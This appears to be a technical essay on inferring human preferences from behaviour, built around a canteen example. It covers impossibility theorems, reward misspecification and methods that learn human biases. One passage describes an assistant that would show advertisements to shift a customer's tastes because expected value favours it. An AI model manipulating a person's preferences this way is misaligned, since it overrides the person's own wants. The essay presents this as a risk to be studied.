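The canteen customer who wants a burger but overestimates the queue has a simple policy of ordering salad if there is a queue and a burger if there isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. The customer's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving burgers, hating them or caring only about something unrelated to food.

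Observing behaviour in a second environment does not help when the planner is unknown. It helped Cao and colleagues because both people had the same known planner. Here, it only gives the observer a longer policy to explain, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce that policy too.

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider how much an assistant could lose by acting in this state of ignorance. They adapt a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which concerns agents that see a distorted version of their reward. Writing Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π when the true reward is R, the bound is

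max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

So whatever the assistant does, under some reward its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

The proof compares a reward with its negation. Suppose the assistant serves 100 lunches, x of them burgers. If a burger is worth 1 and a salad −1, each salad loses 2, and the regret is 2 × (100 − x). If the values are swapped, the regret is 2x. The two regrets always add up to 200, the worst possible regret, so at least one of them must be 100 or more. Serving 50 of each minimises the larger regret, keeping it to 100.

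This is a worst-case bound, and it assumes that each reward and its negative are both possible. An observer who rules out some rewards can do better, but the reasons for ruling them out must come from something other than the behaviour.

### Three degenerate explanations of lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three strange pairs that fit the behaviour and can be built directly from a policy. In the table, "the rule" means ordering salad if there is a queue and a burger if there isn't.

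| Reward | Planner | What an assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Likes burgers, dislikes waiting | Chooses well, but overestimates the queue | A burger every day |
| Everything is worth 0 | Follows the rule whatever the reward | Anything |
| 1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it | Takes the highest immediate reward | Salad if there is a queue, otherwise a burger |
| −1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it | Takes the lowest immediate reward | A burger if there is a queue, otherwise salad |

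The first row is the sensible explanation, and the other three are degenerate. In the second row the customer wants nothing, in the third they never make a mistake, and in the fourth every order they place is a mistake. All four rows predict the same order every day.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, called Occam's razor, gets around many similar impossibility results. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The argument runs as follows:

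1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and another short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does, and choose the highest reward".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

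The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove the result only for "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the instructions they treat as short are in fact short. This requirement is mild, because in ordinary programming languages choosing the highest of several rewards takes only a loop and a comparison.

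Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring a simple reward doesn't exclude them either, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as a reward can be. Requiring a simple planner also fails, because a planner that takes the highest immediate reward is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which the customer wants nothing on some days and wants to follow the rule on the others.

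### Reversing both signs

Every pair also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. For the Boltzmann rule this takes one line of algebra:

exp((−β) × (−R)) = exp(βR)

A customer with β = −1 who values the salad 1 less than the burger picks the salad 73% of the time, as does a customer with β = 1 who values it 1 more. In the causal version, the same equivalence holds for whole sequences of choices, because the soft value changes sign when β and every Q do. In the Q* version, it holds only if the reversed planner also expects to take the worst action at every later step instead of the best.

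In the reverse of the sensible explanation, the customer dislikes burgers, enjoys waiting, overestimates the queue and always picks the option that seems worst. An assistant that accepted this explanation would serve salad every day and make the customer wait as long as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a pair and its mirror image have similar complexity, again in a reasonable language. Reversing the signs twice restores the original, so neither description can be much longer than the other. For example, a program that finds the lowest number is about as long as one that finds the highest. Standard methods avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive. This amounts to a reasonable assumption that people tend towards what they want, but the data cannot confirm it.

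### Whether the sensible explanation is the simplest

The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but they may still be unlikely, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each additional bit of program. If the sensible pair were the simplest, a degenerate pair 50 bits longer would start out about 10¹⁵ times less likely, and the odds would be reversed if the sensible pair were 50 bits longer instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion therefore requires the sensible pair to be appreciably more complex than the degenerate ones, which they offer as a conjecture.

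They give three arguments for it. The first is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes, because one can calculate from it how much value the person loses in every situation. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, where the person loses nothing anywhere or the maximum everywhere, but intricate for real people. In one study they cite, how much people would pay for goods was affected by the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

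Their second argument is that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A description of a particular sensible pair would therefore have to include facts about the person judging, which cannot be found in the policy. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

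A defender of Occam's razor can accept all of this and still reject the conjecture. The sensible pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the conjecture depends on whether any shorter program produces the same behaviour. If people act on something like wants and beliefs, the shortest program for the policy might contain them. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

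The argument also seems too strong, because it would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they too could construct degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Two theories that predict the same events are equally good for most of a physicist's purposes. Simplicity is just as useful for predicting what the customer will order, but the assistant also has to decide which part of the predicted behaviour reflects preferences it should serve and which part reflects errors it should correct. The difference is one of degree, because physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions when they ask what would have happened in other circumstances.

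The argument about information is harder to assess. A pair that yields both the policy and a detailed record of mistakes must be at least as complex as the two together. It is therefore more complex than the policy alone, unless there is a short way to get from the policy to the record. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence that none exists. But if the shortest program for the policy already represents the person's wants, producing the record too would add almost nothing to its length. Whether it does represent them is the point in dispute, so the conjecture remains open. The mirror-image pair is a problem either way, because it is about as simple as the sensible pair even if the conjecture is false.

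### Why better prediction does not help

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without using complexity. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after every possible sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

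He reasons that an assistant meant to do better than an expert has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to drop, which requires a model of the expert's mistakes. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. The perfect table already predicts everything the canteen customer will order, including the salads ordered by mistake, so greater accuracy would not identify which orders were mistakes.

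Researchers face a milder form of this problem in ordinary applications. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward and the noise mean different things in each. If a model omits a relevant fact, the reward it infers may partly reflect the traveller's beliefs or constraints. The penalty for road segments inferred from Pittsburgh taxi drivers may be an example.

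Christiano also does not expect a better understanding of the brain to settle the matter by itself. If we ask what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to maximise. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related objection to the idea that apparent biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power. If the shortcuts evolved, calling them sensible assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

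Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread much further.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer has to add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake, because behaviour cannot supply them. They compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later post, contrasts their answer with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. We attribute preferences to people partly to satisfy those preferences, and the attribution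 that predicts best need not be the right one for that purpose.

People evidently make such assumptions already, since they judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Someone who saw the canteen customer glance at the queue, sigh and order a salad would probably guess that they wanted the burger. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about such mistakes must share assumptions that they did not learn by watching behaviour.

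This is a good argument that shared assumptions exist, but it doesn't show that they are correct, since people could all be misreading each other in the same way. It also seems to conflict with the claim that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Both can be true if people share the basic assumptions and disagree about harder cases. An observer could then rely on shared judgement about the lunch queue, but would find less agreement about whether someone who smokes every day is making a mistake.

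Asking people what they want still requires assumptions. Speech is behaviour, so the policy already includes everything a person would say. A planner that ignores the reward can produce the sentence "I wanted the burger", just as it can produce an order for salad. To treat the sentence as evidence of what the person wanted, the observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly.

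Looking inside the person's head also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Both explanations fit her call, although the rewards they assign her in this hand are exact opposites.

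If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program, we might see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when that chance is high or when it is low. That would settle the question only if the part labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. With a human brain, we would first have to work out which activity represents what.

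The assumptions matter more when the assistant can influence the person. Suppose it could show the canteen customer advertisements that would lead them to order soup every day. One explanation is that the customer now wants soup and is choosing well. Another is that their preferences are unchanged and the advertisements have overridden their choice. Both explanations fit everything the customer does before and after seeing the advertisements.

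Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure which explanation is right may have a reason to interfere. Suppose lunch is currently worth 0.5 to the customer. After the advertisements, it would be worth 0.49 by the customer's old wants and 1 by the new ones. If the assistant gives the new wants just a 3% chance of being genuine, the expected value of showing the advertisements is about 0.505, so the assistant shows them.

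We could rule out all three degenerate pairs and the mirror image by assuming that people want something, that they tend to choose what they want, and that they care about food and time instead of following a rule for its own sake. These simple assumptions would still allow slightly less strange explanations of lunch, such as a customer who really does like salad more whenever there is a queue. Methods for inferring preferences from behaviour therefore make much stronger assumptions about the planner, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) observes.

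An experiment could test whether the customer likes salad more when there is a queue. Suppose the canteen puts up a sign with the true waiting time, and the customer starts ordering a burger every day. These orders fit a customer who wanted burgers all along and had been wrong about the queue, but they also fit a customer who likes burgers only when there is a sign. Most people would choose the first explanation because they assume that accurate information about a queue improves people's choices without changing what they want to eat.

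## How wrong the model of the person can be

Every model of how people turn wants into actions is wrong in some details, since nobody has a complete theory of human error. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are mostly optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, while Skalse and Abate find that small errors in the model can ruin the inference.

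### One choice that a nearly correct model misreads

Hong and colleagues measure a model's error by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its modelled probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero for an exact model. If a customer orders salad 73% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.002.

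Their first result is that when the options form a continuum, the observer can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person's behaviour is as close to the model as we like under every possible reward.

Their example uses a single choice, which we can picture as setting a canteen dial that controls the spiciness of a curry from 0 to 1. A customer's taste θ lies between 0 and 1, and a setting of a is worth a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ) to them. Customers with θ near 0 like mild curry and those with θ near 1 like it hot. The observer sees one customer choose 0.99. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, this choice is 2.7 times as likely from someone who likes hot curry as from someone who likes it mild, so the observer infers a taste for hot curry.

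Suppose that everyone follows the rule except people with θ below 0.001, who like mild curry. They are a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 0.99, a trillionth of the dial's length. The same choice then favours a taste for mild curry by about 400 million to 1. The observer's model is still almost perfect, because people who like mild curry choose a setting there only about once in 1,700 choices and everyone else follows the rule exactly.

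The quirk has to occur in the exact setting the observer happened to see, so Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would arise in practice.

### A condition that limits the damage

They exclude such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. The log probability of any action, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. This means that an action that has started to become less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

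Simple planning problems can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues construct a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

When the condition holds, they obtain this bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The published proof drops a term that can have the wrong sign. With unlimited data, however, the same bound follows from a shorter argument, in which "fit" means the average log probability that a model gives to the person's actions:

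1. No reward can make the observer's model fit better than the true probabilities do.
2. At the true reward, the model's fit falls short of that by exactly the divergence. The reward the observer infers can therefore improve on the true reward's fit by at most the divergence.
3. If the inferred reward is a distance d from the true one, the curvature condition implies that it fits better by at least (c/2)d².

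So d² is at most (2/c) times the divergence. This argument requires the condition to hold only for the observer's model, whereas Hong and colleagues also require it to hold for the person.

For example, a customer who values the salad 0.85 more than the burger would order it 70% of the time at β = 1, but a habit raises this to 73%. An observer who doesn't know about the habit infers a gap of 1, which is 0.15 too high. The bound allows an error of 0.32 if the observer considers gaps of up to 3, and 0.82 if the observer considers gaps of up to 5, because nearly unanimous choices change very little with the size of the gap, which makes c close to zero.

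Two corollaries apply the bound to false beliefs about where actions lead and to short-sightedness. In both cases the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. For a person who discounts by γ* when the observer assumes γ, the limit is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to 7.3. A model that guesses at random among four actions never has a divergence above log 4, or about 1.4. The corollaries show that the error disappears as the model approaches the truth, but they are therefore of almost no use for working out how close the model has to be.

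### Grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues then looked for the dangerous cases in simulations. They used three small grids containing lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The simulated person either underestimated that chance or discounted the future too heavily. The observer had to infer the value of the goal while assuming unbiased planning with Boltzmann noise.

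Whenever the divergence was small, the error in the inferred value was also small. The size of the bias predicted this error less reliably, because the same false belief changed behaviour much more in one grid than in the others.

The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots who misjudged their engines, or whose training had stopped early, produced the same pattern.

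In the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before flying far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled play and treated the program as the true human policy. The observer's model mixed this policy with that of a near-optimal pilot. As the human share rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred pad position fell.

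This result is encouraging, but the design of the tests made it likely. The mixture moves straight towards the true policy and ends there, and in every test the observer had only one number to infer. Researchers who improve a model of people usually correct one bias at a time instead, and if two biases partly offset each other, correcting only one can make the inference worse.

### Asking for the right ranking

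In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and judge an inferred reward by how it ranks policies. Under their looser standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A model is robust to a given kind of error if every reward the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one.

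| Model the observer assumes | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann, Q* version | Any that leave the best action the most frequent one in every state | A wrong β |
| Boltzmann, causal version | Some, with no simple description | A wrong β |

Inferring preferences works worst when a person always chooses their favorite option, because the observer learns nothing about how they rank the others. If a customer always orders salad, the observer can't tell whether they prefer soup to a burger, even with a correct model of how the customer chooses.

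The Q* version does much better by the looser standard, because its observer in effect assumes the most frequent action is the best. This works for people with Thurstone's normal noise and for many others, as long as they take every action at least occasionally. It fails for the customer who avoids burgers because they wrongly believe there is a queue.

It can also fail for someone who follows the causal version. Suppose the motorway is worth 0.5 and each of three routes off the back road is worth 0. At β = 1, the commuter takes the back road 65% of the time because it leads to more options. An observer who assumes the Q* version will conclude that the back road is better.

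None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of where actions lead, even by the looser standard. The discount factor matters because of potential shaping, in which a gain now and a loss later cancel at one discount factor but not at another. Where actions lead matters because rewards can be reshuffled among chance outcomes, as at the drawbridge, and two rewards with the same average under one set of probabilities can have different averages under another.

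Suppose that stopping at a café gives a commuter a reward of 890 immediately and −1,000 one step later. For a commuter who plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.89, these cancel, so the commuter stops half the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.90 concludes that stopping breaks even at that discount factor, when it actually loses 10. An error of only 0.01 in γ has this effect because the two rewards are large and nearly cancel, and with larger rewards the loss could be any size.

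Whether this harms the commuter depends on which discount factor is right for them. If the commuter really values the future at 0.89, a robot that plans with the same wrong 0.90 it used for inference will still choose what the commuter considers best, because the two errors cancel. This holds at least for the Q* version in the same environment. If 0.89 is instead short-sightedness that the commuter wants to overcome, the robot will copy the mistake.

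### Measuring how far wrong the reward is

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards because equivalence classes don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a terrible one. They remove from each reward the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescale both to the same size, and take half the distance between the results. Two rewards at distance 0 rank policies the same way, two at distance 1 rank them in the opposite order, and most unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

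By this measure, any error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes, however small, can leave the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. In one of their examples, a person is on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose the person gets −1 for landing straight and 2 for landing on either diagonal. A step to the right then gives 1 on average, so the person often takes it. An observer who thinks the ground is dry, so that every step lands straight, will infer that the person likes landing straight, when it is the only one of the three outcomes they dislike.

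They also prove that no continuous model tolerates arbitrary small changes in the person's policy, and both Boltzmann versions are continuous. At β = 1, a customer who values the salad 0.01 more than the burger orders it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less orders it 49.75% of the time. The two customers behave almost identically but rank the dishes in opposite order. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out, as in the café example.

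In this second result, the customer loses only 0.01 per lunch when the assistant gets their ranking backwards. This counts as a complete failure only because the distance measures losses relative to everything at stake under the true reward, which here is very little. The errors in γ and in the outcomes are more serious because the amounts at stake can be large.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is a worst-case one, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. An observer who could rule out such pairs in advance might be safe, but would need to be certain they hadn't also ruled out the true reward.

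### Why the two answers differ

The two groups measure error differently. If an observer infers that every reward is half its true size, Hong and colleagues count a large error, while Skalse and Abate count none because the ranking is unchanged. If an observer reverses a preference of 0.01, Hong and colleagues count an error of 0.02, while Skalse and Abate count the largest error possible.

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, because they treat identifiability as a separate problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave their assumption of strong log-concavity mostly unexamined.

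The two objections are closely linked. If the gain and the loss at the café can grow together without changing what the observer's model predicts, the fit is flat in that direction, so the curvature c is zero and the bound disappears. The same happens if rewards can be reshuffled among chance outcomes. Strong log-concavity therefore excludes the ambiguities that lead to the negative results about discounting and outcomes.

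Both sets of results can be right. A nearly correct model is good enough when a few features of limited size describe the reward and the behaviour determines each of them, as in the lunar lander tests. It may not be enough when large gains and losses nearly cancel over time, as they do in decisions about debt or smoking. Discount factors are also hard to get right. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates for people vary widely.

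*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a more hopeful result for a person who behaves in every environment as if pursuing a single reward close to the true one. Someone slightly mistaken about the goal of a task might behave this way. A robot that learns from this person does about as well as the person, even in other environments from the same set, but further demonstrations don't remove the remaining loss. A short-sighted person usually doesn't fit this description, because the reward that explains their behaviour changes from one environment to another.

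### When a wrong β does no harm

Overestimating β did real damage in the simulations, but a wrong β is harmless in the theorem because the observer there is free to rescale the reward. An observer who assumes β = 10 when it is really 1 infers rewards a tenth of their true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

This works only if the observer considers the smaller rewards. Suppose the canteen customer with β = 1 values the salad 1 more than the burger and orders it 73 times out of 100. Suppose also that an observer assumes β = 10 and considers only a gap of 1 in either direction or no gap at all. Under these assumptions, 27 burger orders would be almost impossible if the customer preferred salad, and the data are about 10⁸⁷ times more likely if the customer is indifferent. More lunches only strengthen the wrong answer, so even unlimited data does not prevent the error if the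 size of the reward is fixed in advance.

With few observations, the prior has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the observer's prior for the gap is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the customer orders salad four times out of five. The probability that the customer prefers salad is then 56% if the observer assumes β = 0.1, 85% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 10. If the customer keeps ordering salad at the same rate, all three probabilities approach 100%. If the observer rescaled the prior to match the assumed β, the probability would be the same for every β, even after only five orders.

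A wrong β can also matter when the robot itself chooses its actions noisily, because the size of the rewards then affects what it does. Villin and colleagues score policies by their reward plus a bonus for randomness. On this score, the upper limit on the loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is four times as high for a 20% error as for a 10% error, however much data the robot has.

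### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

An observer can have the right β, discount factor and choice rule and still be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

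Simulated people guided a robot across grids containing lava, with 24 randomly generated cases for each kind of mistake the robot made about the choice set. The table gives the average regret compared with a robot that knew the real choice set, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

| Is the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
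| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, one of which accounts for half of that average.

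The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set that the robot has in mind. Suppose a customer values salad at 3, soup at 2, a burger at 1 and a stale sandwich at 0. They arrive late, find only the burger and the sandwich left, and take the burger. The observer compares the customer's true tastes with exactly the opposite tastes, at β = 1:

| Options the observer assumes | What the burger suggests |
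|---|---|
| Burger, sandwich | True tastes, by 2.7 to 1 |
| Salad, soup, burger, sandwich | Opposite tastes, by 2.7 to 1 |
| Salad, soup, burger | Opposite tastes, by 7.4 to 1 |

Including the sandwich reduces the error, because the observer at least sees that the customer preferred something else. If the customer arrives late every day, the odds multiply each time.

A more natural bias led to a similar mistake. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who assumed that every demonstration had to end at the goal, and so gave a long demonstration that passed through lava. The robot treated a path that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere as one the person had considered and rejected, so it inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67.

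When the person would choose the same option from choice set X or Y, the robot's mistakes about which set they had can cancel on average. If the robot does worse by assuming X when the truth is Y, it does better by the same amount by assuming Y when the truth is X. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both situations are equally likely, which is why the first two rows of the regret table are mirror images.

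They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a larger choice set, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This advice has limits. For the late customer, assuming all four meals were available is safer than assuming the wrong three, but it still leads to the opposite conclusion about the customer's tastes. The robot in the peanut example also assumed too many options, and it would need to know what the shopper had noticed to avoid that mistake.

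## Learning a person's errors together with their values

An observer with a poor model of human error can try to learn a better one from data. Behaviour alone is not enough, because for any reward, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Methods that learn errors and values together therefore use other information, such as a task whose goal the observer already knows, or an outside opinion about which choices were mistakes. Whether these methods work on real people depends largely on how easy that information is to get.

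### Tasks whose rewards the observer knows

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who sees only this one missed deadline can't rule out that the student wanted to finish late. Watching the same student work towards other deadlines that they clearly wanted to meet would help.

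Shah and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks and that the observer knows the reward in some of them.

1. On the tasks with known rewards, train a neural network to predict the person's actions from a map and a reward.
2. On each remaining task, keep the network fixed and adjust a guessed reward until the predicted actions match the person's.

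The layers of this network apply an approximate version of the Bellman equation ten times. Some of the numbers in the equation are adjustable, so the network can learn to make the same planning mistakes as the person.

Another version doesn't require any known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to copy a simulated perfect planner, uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts both together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting from a perfect planner steers the search away from the mirror-image explanation.

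The tests used 14-by-14 grids and twelve kinds of simulated person. Six made no random errors: a perfect planner, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, and one who underestimated it. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. Each score is the reward a robot would earn by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

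| How the observer models planning | No random slips | Random slips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that copies a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Exact calculation assuming near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

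Learning the planner gave the best average scores, mainly because the learned networks worked both for people who made random errors and for those who didn't. Five of the six people in the second group had a systematic bias, yet the learned networks did no better on that group than the network that assumed perfect planning. An exact calculation with the same wrong assumption scored 96%, so in these cases replacing exact planning with a neural network lowered the score more than ignoring the biases did. Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the score was about 99%, compared with 76% for the network that assumed Boltzmann planning.

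Shah and colleagues also tried learning the network and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner. The score fell to the same 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the network learned to predict actions without using the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planners do. Yet when the walls of the grid moved, this version predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. The exact calculation, which recovered that planner's reward almost perfectly, predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good. Choosing the method that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest-scoring reward.

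People could not easily supply the data that the first algorithm used. It learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and the simulated person's action in every square of each grid. An experimenter can announce rewards, as in the calibration tasks for β, but only for a few tasks, and people may plan differently for points than for themselves. Shah and colleagues also say that it is a strong assumption that a person plans the same way in every task, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Assuming that people are nearly optimal requires no extra data, but this assumption is more plausible when someone is driving home than when someone is smoking.

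### Known goals that reveal false beliefs

The observer needs less data if only one kind of error is unknown. Suppose a colleague asks a canteen customer to fetch a salad or a burger, whichever is quicker. Both counters take equally long, but the customer fetches the salad 95% of the time. If β is 0.2 per minute, the customer must believe that the burger takes about 15 minutes longer.

When buying their own lunch, the same customer picks the salad 73% of the time, so the salad seems better to them overall, by the equivalent of 5 minutes of waiting. They expect it to save them 15 minutes, so they must like the burger itself more, by the equivalent of 10 minutes. This assumes that they mind waiting equally on both occasions. Without the errand, the observer would have concluded that they prefer salad.

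Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply this reasoning to sequences of actions. They use the causal version of the Boltzmann model, but calculate the soft values from where the person thinks each action leads. On tasks with known rewards, they search for the beliefs that best explain the person's actions. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer the reward in a new task.

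A single known task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs about what their actions do, because the person might believe that every action leads to the best possible place for that task. Tasks with different goals rule this out, since one set of beliefs has to fit them all. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs to results that some real action could produce. Under this restriction, a person may think that one button does what another does, but not that it does something no button can do.

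In a simulated grid, ordinary IRL failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, but IRL succeeded when it used beliefs already learned from behavior with known goals. Learning the rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, so the known goals were essential.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known goals. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method fitted their play with a model in which the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this model to help the players. For each button press, the program computed where the player expected the lander to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players then landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended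 actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This shows the model was useful but is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts too slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have helped any player. The study also didn't infer any of the players' rewards, so the evidence that learned beliefs improve reward inference comes only from simulations.

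When someone is learning to steer a robot arm or a wheelchair, their goal is easy to know because an instructor can ask them to reach a particular spot. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which is less likely for a beginner. It has worked only with simple beliefs, which took at most seven numbers to describe in continuous tasks such as Lunar Lander.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

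Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, however much they care about public health. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh health and freedom differently will make different decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how much an observer can learn about people's preferences from decisions made under this kind of uncertainty.

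The main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose an unnecessary treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the average loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so treating is better whenever q is greater than c. To learn c, the observer only has to find the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor who starts to treat at a risk of 10% regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

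To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, the observer needs to see about

log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 1,845. If every case is clear, p is 0 and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method could do better by more than a constant factor.

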